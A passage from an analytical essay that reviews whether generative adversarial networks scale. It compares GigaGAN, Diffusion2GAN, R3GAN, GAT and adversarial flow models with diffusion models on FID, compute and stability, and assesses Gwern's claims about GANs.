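Early in training, generated images have such obvious flaws that the discriminator can identify them without using the prompt. To make it use the prompt, Kang and colleagues also gave it images with randomly chosen captions and trained it to reject them. As the table shows, this improved FID only when they used generated images as well as real ones.

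**Losses from CLIP.** The CLIP loss rewards the generator when CLIP can pick out an image's prompt from among other captions. Adding it lowered FID by 4.3, slightly more than adding attention had. The second discriminator takes its features from a frozen CLIP image encoder. GigaGAN's generator thus learns partly from a network that stays fixed during training, which an ordinary GAN lacks.

The most informative comparison in the table is between the enlarged StyleGAN2 and the redesigned network, which are almost the same size. StyleGAN2, with 158.9 million parameters, had an FID of 34.07, while the redesigned network, with 161.9 million, had 19.18 even before the CLIP losses. This is a little unfair to StyleGAN2, since the table has no tuned version of the enlarged network. The final model improved the FID from 13.67 to 9.18, but that doesn't measure the benefit of size, because the model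 was four times larger than the one before it and also trained on about 1 billion images instead of 26 million.

### GigaGAN against diffusion models

A second GAN, with 359 million parameters, enlarges the 64-pixel images to 512 pixels and brings the system's total to 1 billion parameters. On COCO, GigaGAN had an FID of 9.09, against 9.62 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model of about the same size. Training GigaGAN took 4,783 A100-days, against 6,250 for Stable Diffusion, and generating an image took 0.13 seconds, against 2.9. Some larger models had better FIDs, including Google's diffusion model Imagen (7.27).

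GigaGAN's lead over Stable Diffusion is too small to mean much. Sauer and colleagues reported an FID of 8.59 for Stable Diffusion on COCO, which would put it ahead of GigaGAN. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that the models in their comparison differed in training data, text encoders and image resolution. They also warned that a lower FID didn't necessarily mean better images, and suggested that COCO might be an unusual case for the metric. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 had a worse FID (10.39) than GigaGAN, yet Kang and colleagues judged its images more realistic and more faithful to the prompt. In random samples, GigaGAN made more structural mistakes, such as beds with the wrong number of legs.

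GigaGAN was also trained on ImageNet, where every model uses the same data. At 256 × 256 pixels it had an FID of 3.45, better than the 4.01 of Dhariwal and Nichol's best two-stage system but worse than the 2.27 of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model built from transformer layers. Gwern counted a preference for precision over recall among GANs' advantages, but GigaGAN favored precision about as much as the two-stage system did, with precision and recall of 0.84 and 0.61 against 0.85 and 0.62.

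The second network, the upsampler, had a clearer advantage. When enlarging pictures from 128 to 1,024 pixels, a GigaGAN upsampler had an FID of 1.54 and took 0.13 seconds, while Stable Diffusion's upscaler had 9.39 and took 7.75 seconds. Enlarging is easier for a GAN because the generator can learn from the difference between its output and the known large original of each small image. Gwern's list of GAN research, the *‘GAN’ directory*, includes two successors to GigaGAN, VideoGigaGAN (2024) and AuraSR, both upscalers.

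### What GigaGAN does for Gwern's claim

GigaGAN largely confirms Gwern's prediction that GANs would work well at scale if someone made a real effort. Trained with somewhat less compute than Stable Diffusion, it learned to generate images from arbitrary prompts and does so about 20 times faster than Stable Diffusion. This shows that GANs can train on varied web data.

The result is much less favourable to the claim in *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned* that scaling "actually fixes the instability issues". Kang and colleagues had far more data than ImageNet offers, but enlarging StyleGAN2 still made its training unstable. They needed new attention layers and a new discriminator, and they also relied on CLIP. The gap between 34.07 and 19.18 at nearly equal size also counts against Gwern's view that architecture hardly matters. Those were short runs, and he could reply that the gap would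 shrink with more training, but the instability gave Kang and colleagues little reason to train the enlarged StyleGAN2 for longer.

Gwern's earlier remark that StyleGAN would never work well on varied data gives him a better defence. GigaGAN and StyleGAN-T both descend from StyleGAN, and attention, one of GigaGAN's main additions, was already part of BigGAN. Neither group tried enlarging BigGAN on web data, so the claim that BigGAN would have remained stable is still untested. But this defence requires him to accept that architecture matters a great deal, because it assumes that StyleGAN can't work on varied data without extensive redesign and that BigGAN can.

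Kang and colleagues called their experiments "a conclusive answer about the scalability of GANs". The experiments settle whether a GAN of this size can work, but one large model doesn't establish a scaling trend. In 2025, *Scalable GANs with Transformers* still described the scalability of GANs as undiscussed.

### Distilling a diffusion model into a GAN

GigaGAN also outperformed the fast, distilled diffusion models available in 2023. Distillation trains a "student" model to produce in one or a few steps what its "teacher" produces in many. In a separate comparison on COCO, GigaGAN had an FID of 21.1, while a distilled Stable Diffusion had 37.3 with two steps and 26.0 with four.

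A year later Minguk Kang, GigaGAN's first author, led a project that distilled a diffusion model into a GAN. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs*, argued that a GAN trained from scratch has to learn two things at once, which random input should correspond to which image and how to turn one into the other. A trained diffusion model already provides the first, because with a deterministic sampler it always turns the same noise and prompt into the same image.

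Their method, Diffusion2GAN, uses this in three steps:

1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates 3 million images, in 50 steps each, and the researchers store every image with its prompt and starting noise.
2. A one-step generator, which starts from Stable Diffusion's own weights, learns to reproduce each image from its noise and prompt. The loss compares visual features, because matching the raw values gives much worse images.
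3. A discriminator, which also starts from Stable Diffusion's weights, joins the training and pushes the generator towards more realistic images.

The second step alone reached an FID of 15.94 on COCO after 36.0 A100-days. Adding the discriminator lowered FID to 9.29 and raised the total to 43.6 A100-days, so adversarial training was still valuable, but as a short final stage. Diffusion2GAN nearly matched GigaGAN's FID of 9.09 with less than 1% of the compute, and it had higher recall (0.64 against 0.60). Kang and colleagues also re-scored Stable Diffusion 1.5 at an FID of 8.74, which reversed GigaGAN's earlier lead.

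Diffusion2GAN's 43.6 A100-days don't include training its teacher, Stable Diffusion, which took 6,250 A100-days. With that included, Diffusion2GAN took more compute than GigaGAN. The figure probably also excludes generating the 3 million stored images, which would take about 90 A100-days if done one at a time at Stable Diffusion's speed of 2.59 seconds per image.

A laboratory that wanted a fast image generator in 2024 could download Stable Diffusion and distill it into a student model in perhaps a hundred or so A100-days. Training a new GAN would take thousands of A100-days, with some risk of collapse, and the result would be no faster. Speed was the most practical advantage Gwern had claimed for GANs, so laboratories had a good reason to avoid large GANs even if they believed that GANs scale well.

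Distillation has limits, so there is still some reason to train GANs from scratch. A student that learns only from its teacher's images can't be expected to produce better ones, and human raters still preferred the many-step teachers overall. When Kang and colleagues distilled SDXL, a larger diffusion model, the student's FID matched the teacher's, but its images for a given prompt were less varied. This loss of diversity persisted as they enlarged the student and teacher.

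The cost argument can't explain why researchers left GANs in 2019 and 2020, because there was no Stable Diffusion to distill then. But by 2024, investment in diffusion models had made returning to large GANs much harder to justify.

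## GAN scaling studies and adversarial fine-tuning, 2025–2026

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (January 2025), Huang, Aaron Gokaslan (who had earlier supplied data to Tensorfork) and colleagues disputed the common belief that GANs are hard to train. They argued that designs such as StyleGAN2 rely on many poorly understood tricks because their loss is badly behaved, and that a better-founded loss makes the tricks unnecessary. They called the resulting GAN R3GAN.

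An ordinary discriminator scores each image separately, so a generator can lower its loss by moving all its images just past the boundary between generated and real ones, even if its images are nearly identical to each other. R3GAN's discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one, so the loss depends on the difference D(G(z)) − D(x). Earlier theoretical work had shown that this pairing removes the local minima in which a generator omits part of the data. Huang and colleagues added the R1 penalty for real images and a matching one, R2, for generated images.

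"The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!" tests the loss on images of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the ordinary loss and the relative one. With both penalties, training was stable, and the generator produced 693 of the combinations under the ordinary loss and all 1,000 under the relative one. R1 alone is proven to give local convergence, but only for networks that are already near the solution. Early in training the networks are far from it, and a penalty on real images does little to restrain the discriminator's response to generated ones.

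Huang and colleagues then tested changes to StyleGAN2 in short runs on 256 × 256-pixel photographs of faces. The original had an FID of 7.52. Removing all its tricks raised the FID to 12.46, and the new loss lowered it only to 11.65. Modern convolutional layers then lowered it to 7.05 with about the same number of parameters, so most of the recovery came from the network. Huang and colleagues say the stable loss made the redesign possible, but they also describe training as stable before they changed the loss. These runs don't show whether the modern network would have failed with the old loss.

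With full training, R3GAN had an FID of 2.75 on the faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, its FID was 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a diffusion model that needs 79 passes per image. Its recall was 0.59, a little below the 0.63 or so of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't yet tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or text-to-image generation. R3GAN is good evidence that a simple GAN can be stable and competitive on small images, but these results don't show how its performance changes with scale.

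### A scaling law for GANs

Sangeek Hyun, Minkyu Lee and Jae-Pil Heo looked for such a trend in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They don't accept StyleGAN-T or GigaGAN as evidence of scalability, because each project focused on one large model tuned extensively for its task. Such a model doesn't show that larger ones will keep improving without new tuning.

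GAT is a GAN that uses transformers for both the generator and the discriminator, with a loss based on R3GAN's. It generates compressed images instead of pixels. A pretrained autoencoder turns each 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell. GAT learns to generate such grids, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them back into images. Many diffusion models also generate compressed images and then decode them.

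Hyun and colleagues found that enlarging a GAN at a fixed learning rate often makes training diverge. When they trained their second-smallest model at the learning rate of the smallest, it had an FID of 56.72. At half that rate, it had 15.61. (They computed these two scores from 5,000 images, which gives higher values than the usual 50,000.)

Their explanation starts from a single unit in a layer. Its output is w·x, where w is a list of weights and x an input with d channels, d being the layer's width. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to this output, a training step with learning rate η changes w by −ηgx. The output for the same input then changes by

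−ηg‖x‖² ≈ −ηgd

because normalization gives each channel a variance of about 1, which makes ‖x‖² roughly equal to d. At a fixed learning rate, doubling the width therefore doubles the change in output per step. In a GAN, this means that each network faces a faster-changing opponent. To keep the change constant, Hyun and colleagues reduce the learning rate in proportion to width:

η = η_base × d_base / d

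They offer this as intuition, not a full proof, and the rule makes no allowance for depth, although their larger models are also deeper.

Hyun and colleagues say that diffusion transformers, unlike GANs, scale with identical settings at every size. The difference is probably one of degree. In *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues write that the compute needed to tune settings at large sizes limits diffusion transformers too, and they adapt a method from language models for transferring settings from small models to large ones.

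The other obstacle was that the generator's early layers did almost nothing, as in GigaGAN. Removing one of them barely changed the image, so a larger generator would have wasted much of its extra capacity. Hyun and colleagues had the generator produce four versions of each image, at equal intervals through its layers, and added noise to them before passing them to the discriminator, with the most noise on the earliest version and none on the last. Since only coarse structure survives heavy noise, the early layers learn to produce it and later ones add detail. This worked better than shrinking the early versions to lower resolutions, which gave worse results than no early supervision at all.

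With these two changes, larger models did better on ImageNet at 256 × 256. An epoch is one pass through the dataset:

| Model | Width | Generator parameters | Learning rate | FID after 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 384 | 29 million | 0.0004 | 15.24 |
| GAT-B | 768 | 117 million | 0.0002 | 9.53 |
| GAT-L | 1,024 | 409 million | 0.00015 | 4.60 |
| GAT-XL | 1,152 | 602 million | 0.000133 | 4.02 |

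The discriminator grew along with the generator. In separate tests, enlarging only the discriminator improved FID more than enlarging only the generator did.

Hyun and colleagues then fitted a power law to one point per model, using GAT-XL after 40 epochs and the others after 20:

FID ≈ 3.52 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.456)

Here C is the total training compute, including the discriminator's, in billions of arithmetic operations. Doubling the compute multiplies FID by 2^(−0.456), or about 0.73, and halving FID takes 2^(1/0.456), or about 4.6, times the compute. This agrees well with a measurement outside the fit. When Hyun and colleagues doubled GAT-XL's training from 20 epochs to 40, its FID fell from 4.02 to 2.96, or 0.74 times its earlier value.

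Gwern had complained in 2022 that no scaling law for GANs existed. This is one, but it is rough, with two adjustable constants fitted to only four points. Reading compute off the fitted line, those points span less than a 40-fold range, and the figures of 0.73 and 4.6 hold only within it. The formula also has no floor, so its predicted FID approaches zero as compute grows, which is implausible because the autoencoder adds errors of its own. A different combination of model size and training length might also have given a lower FID for the same compute, and therefore a different exponent.

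### GAT against diffusion and flow models

After 60 epochs, GAT-XL had an FID of 2.18, better than the 3.43 that MeanFlow, the paper's main one-step comparison, had after 240. MeanFlow is a relative of diffusion models that learns to go from noise to image in a single step. GAT-XL also did better on a version of FID that uses CLIP's features, with 1.86 against 3.17, so its lead over MeanFlow doesn't depend on the usual classifier. The best many-step models still have lower FIDs than GAT-XL. LightningDiT, for example, has 1.35, but it takes 500 passes through its network to make each image.

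The number of epochs understates the compute GAT needs, because each step trains a discriminator as well as a generator. GAT took about 18 days to train for 60 epochs on eight GPUs. The diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2 took about 36 days to train for 1,400 epochs on eight more powerful GPUs, and reached an FID of 2.27. Each GAT epoch took almost 12 times as long, partly because its GPUs were slower. GAT still reached a slightly better FID in less time overall.

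GAT also depends on DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. While GAT's discriminator learns to recognize real images, it also learns to reproduce DINOv2's representations of them. Without this second task, GAT-S's FID after 20 epochs rose from 22.08 to 38.99, again measured on 5,000 images. The scaling law therefore describes a GAN that gets considerable help from a pretrained network. Diffusion models also benefit from this kind of help, and GAT compares less favorably with them when they receive it. SiT-XL/2, a flow-matching model of similar size, had an FID of 2.06 without such help and 1.42 with it, using 500 passes per image.

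In one direct comparison, Hyun and colleagues tested GAT-B against a diffusion transformer the same size as its generator, using the same amount of data. On 256 × 256 faces, GAT-B had an FID of 9.74 and the diffusion transformer had 10.49. The GAN used more compute because of its discriminator, and a comparison at one size can't show which family improves faster as models grow. On COCO, a text-to-image version of GAT had an FID of 7.98, while the best diffusion transformer in the comparison had 5.40 with 50 steps.

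No published study appears to have fitted scaling laws to GANs and diffusion models with matched data and compute, and the separate laws that exist measure different things. In *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) fitted the training loss of models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters. They estimated the best model size for each of several compute budgets and fitted a power law to those best cases, which is more careful than taking one run per size. They also found that the trend in loss matches the trend in FID, even across datasets, which suggests that FID could be used to compare GANs and diffusion models fairly.

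The fitted exponents can't supply that comparison. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) gives a law for diffusion models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters:

loss = 0.3675 × F^(−0.014) + 0.015

where F is training compute. The floor of 0.015 reflects the fact that no network can recover the exact noise from a noisy image. Doubling the compute removes only about 1% of the reducible loss, while GAT's law has FID falling by 27%. It would be a mistake to conclude that GANs scale 27 times better. One formula describes errors in predicting noise and the other describes the statistics of finished images, and a small change in the first may correspond to a large change in the second.

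### Why a GAN's generator drifts

Hyun and colleagues attribute instability mainly to step size. In *Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues at ByteDance identify a problem with the GAN loss itself. The loss requires the generated images to have the right distribution, but it doesn't specify which random input should produce which image. If the data are half cats and half dogs, a generator could turn one half of its possible inputs into cats and the other half into dogs, do the reverse, or divide the inputs in countless other ways, and all these solutions would be equally good. The choice depends on the starting weights and on chance, and the generator can keep drifting between solutions during training. Flow matching avoids this problem because its training procedure determines a single correct solution.

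Lin and colleagues narrow the choice with a penalty on the distance between an input and its output:

penalty = λ × average of ‖G(z) − z‖² / n

Here n is the number of values in z, which is the same as the number in the (compressed) image, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Among the mappings that reproduce the data, the penalty is smallest for the one that moves the noise least. Brenier's theorem, from optimal transport theory, guarantees that exactly one such mapping exists for Gaussian noise and squared distance. In a one-dimensional test, ordinary GANs learned different mappings from different random starts, while the penalized models always learned the same one.

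The penalty also conflicts with the adversarial loss, since it is smallest when the generator returns its input unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore reduce λ during training. Without the penalty, their small ImageNet model diverged, with FIDs above 170 at every strength of gradient penalty they tried. After 100 epochs, its FID was 29.4 with λ held at 0.2 and 8.51 with λ falling from 0.2 to 0.01.

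This is strong evidence that the transport penalty stabilizes Lin and colleagues' design, which uses a nearly standard transformer and no pretrained feature network. It doesn't show that every GAN needs one, since GAT trained stably without it. The penalty also doesn't remove the other difficulties of adversarial training, since Lin and colleagues still use gradient penalties and sometimes have to reset the discriminator to keep its gradients useful.

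Their largest standard model, with 28 layers, had a one-step FID of 2.38 on ImageNet at 256 × 256. They then made the generator deeper by running the image through the same layers repeatedly within a single pass. This lowered FID to 2.08 with 56 layers and 1.94 with 112. The 112-layer model has the same number of parameters as the 28-layer one but uses about four times the compute to generate an image, so it gained quality partly by giving up speed. Its FID was slightly better than that of a 28-layer model that took four separate steps (2.02).

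The same experiments come closer than GAT's to a matched comparison, because several rivals used the same autoencoder and almost the same transformer. From about 130 million to 675 million parameters, MeanFlow's FID fell from 6.17 to 3.43, or 44%, while the adversarial models' fell from 3.05 to 2.38, or 22%. The adversarial models may gain less from size, but the percentages are hard to compare because those models started much closer to any lower limit on FID and the two groups used different kinds of guidance. Without guidance, the adversarial models' FID fell by 34%. Training compute also differed, with Lin and colleagues' largest model using 1.88 times as much as AlphaFlow, a one-step flow model with an FID of 2.81.

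### Adversarial training as a finishing stage

Other recent work leaves most of the learning to diffusion or flow matching and uses a discriminator only at the end. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, April 2026), a follow-up paper, used one to improve many-step models without making them faster. A flow-matching network receives a partly noisy image and predicts the direction in which it should change. The usual loss is the squared error of that prediction, which does not depend on whether the error will be visible in the finished image. Lin and colleagues replaced this loss with a discriminator that learns to distinguish true directions from predicted ones. It scores a direction by how fast its output changes along that direction.

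They applied this to SiT-XL/2 after 1,400 epochs of ordinary training. Ten epochs of adversarial training lowered its FID without guidance from 8.26 to 3.63, while ten more epochs of flow matching instead gave 8.64. JiT, a flow-matching model that works directly on pixels, improved from 7.17 to 3.57. The gains were smaller with the best guidance setting for each model. SiT's FID fell from 2.06 to 1.53, and JiT's from 1.86 to 1.80.

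The control run shows that the new objective caused the improvement in SiT. Lin and colleagues still recommend training with flow matching first and switching to the adversarial objective afterwards. When they trained a smaller model from scratch with the adversarial objective, FID improved more slowly per epoch than with flow matching, and each generator update required several discriminator updates.

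*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, October 2026) uses adversarial training for distillation. It starts a one-step generator from the weights of a trained text-to-image model, then trains it with only an adversarial loss and no further help from the teacher. On 10,000 COCO prompts, the one-step version of SDXL had an FID of 11.03, against 19.29 for SDXL itself, and the one-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had 13.73, against 18.01 for the original. These numbers overstate the improvement. The students learn from real images, which may help them match the statistics of photographs, and the Stable Diffusion student scored lower than its teacher on all four measures of human preference or prompt-following except the basic CLIP score.

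Li and colleagues had to redesign the discriminator, even though it processes images through DINOv3, a frozen pretrained network, and only the small networks on top are trained. Training collapsed when these small networks were unmodified transformers. Li and colleagues attributed this to ordinary attention's unlimited sensitivity to its input, which GigaGAN's developers had also suspected as a cause. Once this sensitivity was limited, the transformer discriminator worked and gave an FID of 14.54, better than the 19.02 of a convolutional one.

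Training still deteriorated in long runs. The discriminator mixes DINOv3's features in random proportions, and Li and colleagues concluded that the generator and discriminator were adapting to one particular mixture. Standard remedies for a discriminator that memorizes its data didn't help, but drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps lowered the best FID to 12.08. A stricter gradient penalty brought it to 11.03. A larger version of DINOv3 made the results worse. The generator had about 2 billion parameters and could already make good images when these problems arose, which counts against the idea that size alone makes training stable. The problems are weaker evidence against Gwern's claim about data, because Li and colleagues used only 500,000 images.

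Developers of large image generators also use adversarial training in a supporting role. Microsoft trained Lens, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, by flow matching on about 800 million images and refined it with reinforcement learning. It included an adversarial loss when distilling the model into a four-step version (*Lens*, 2026).

Gwern has since proposed a similar role for GANs in language modelling. In an online comment, he noted that attempts to generate text with GANs had never worked, and attributed much of this to their tiny scale. But he suspected that direct generative training is too efficient for GANs to replace it, and that they would be more useful as an extra phase for sharpening an ordinary language model. He knew of no direct attempt at this, unless one counts training on human preferences, where a model that scores answers acts somewhat like a discriminator. The SiT and JiT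 results are encouraging, but they come from images and don't show that the idea would work for text. His view that direct training is more efficient also fits Lin and colleagues' advice to start with flow matching. If so, researchers had a reason other than fashion to prefer direct training, even if GANs can scale.
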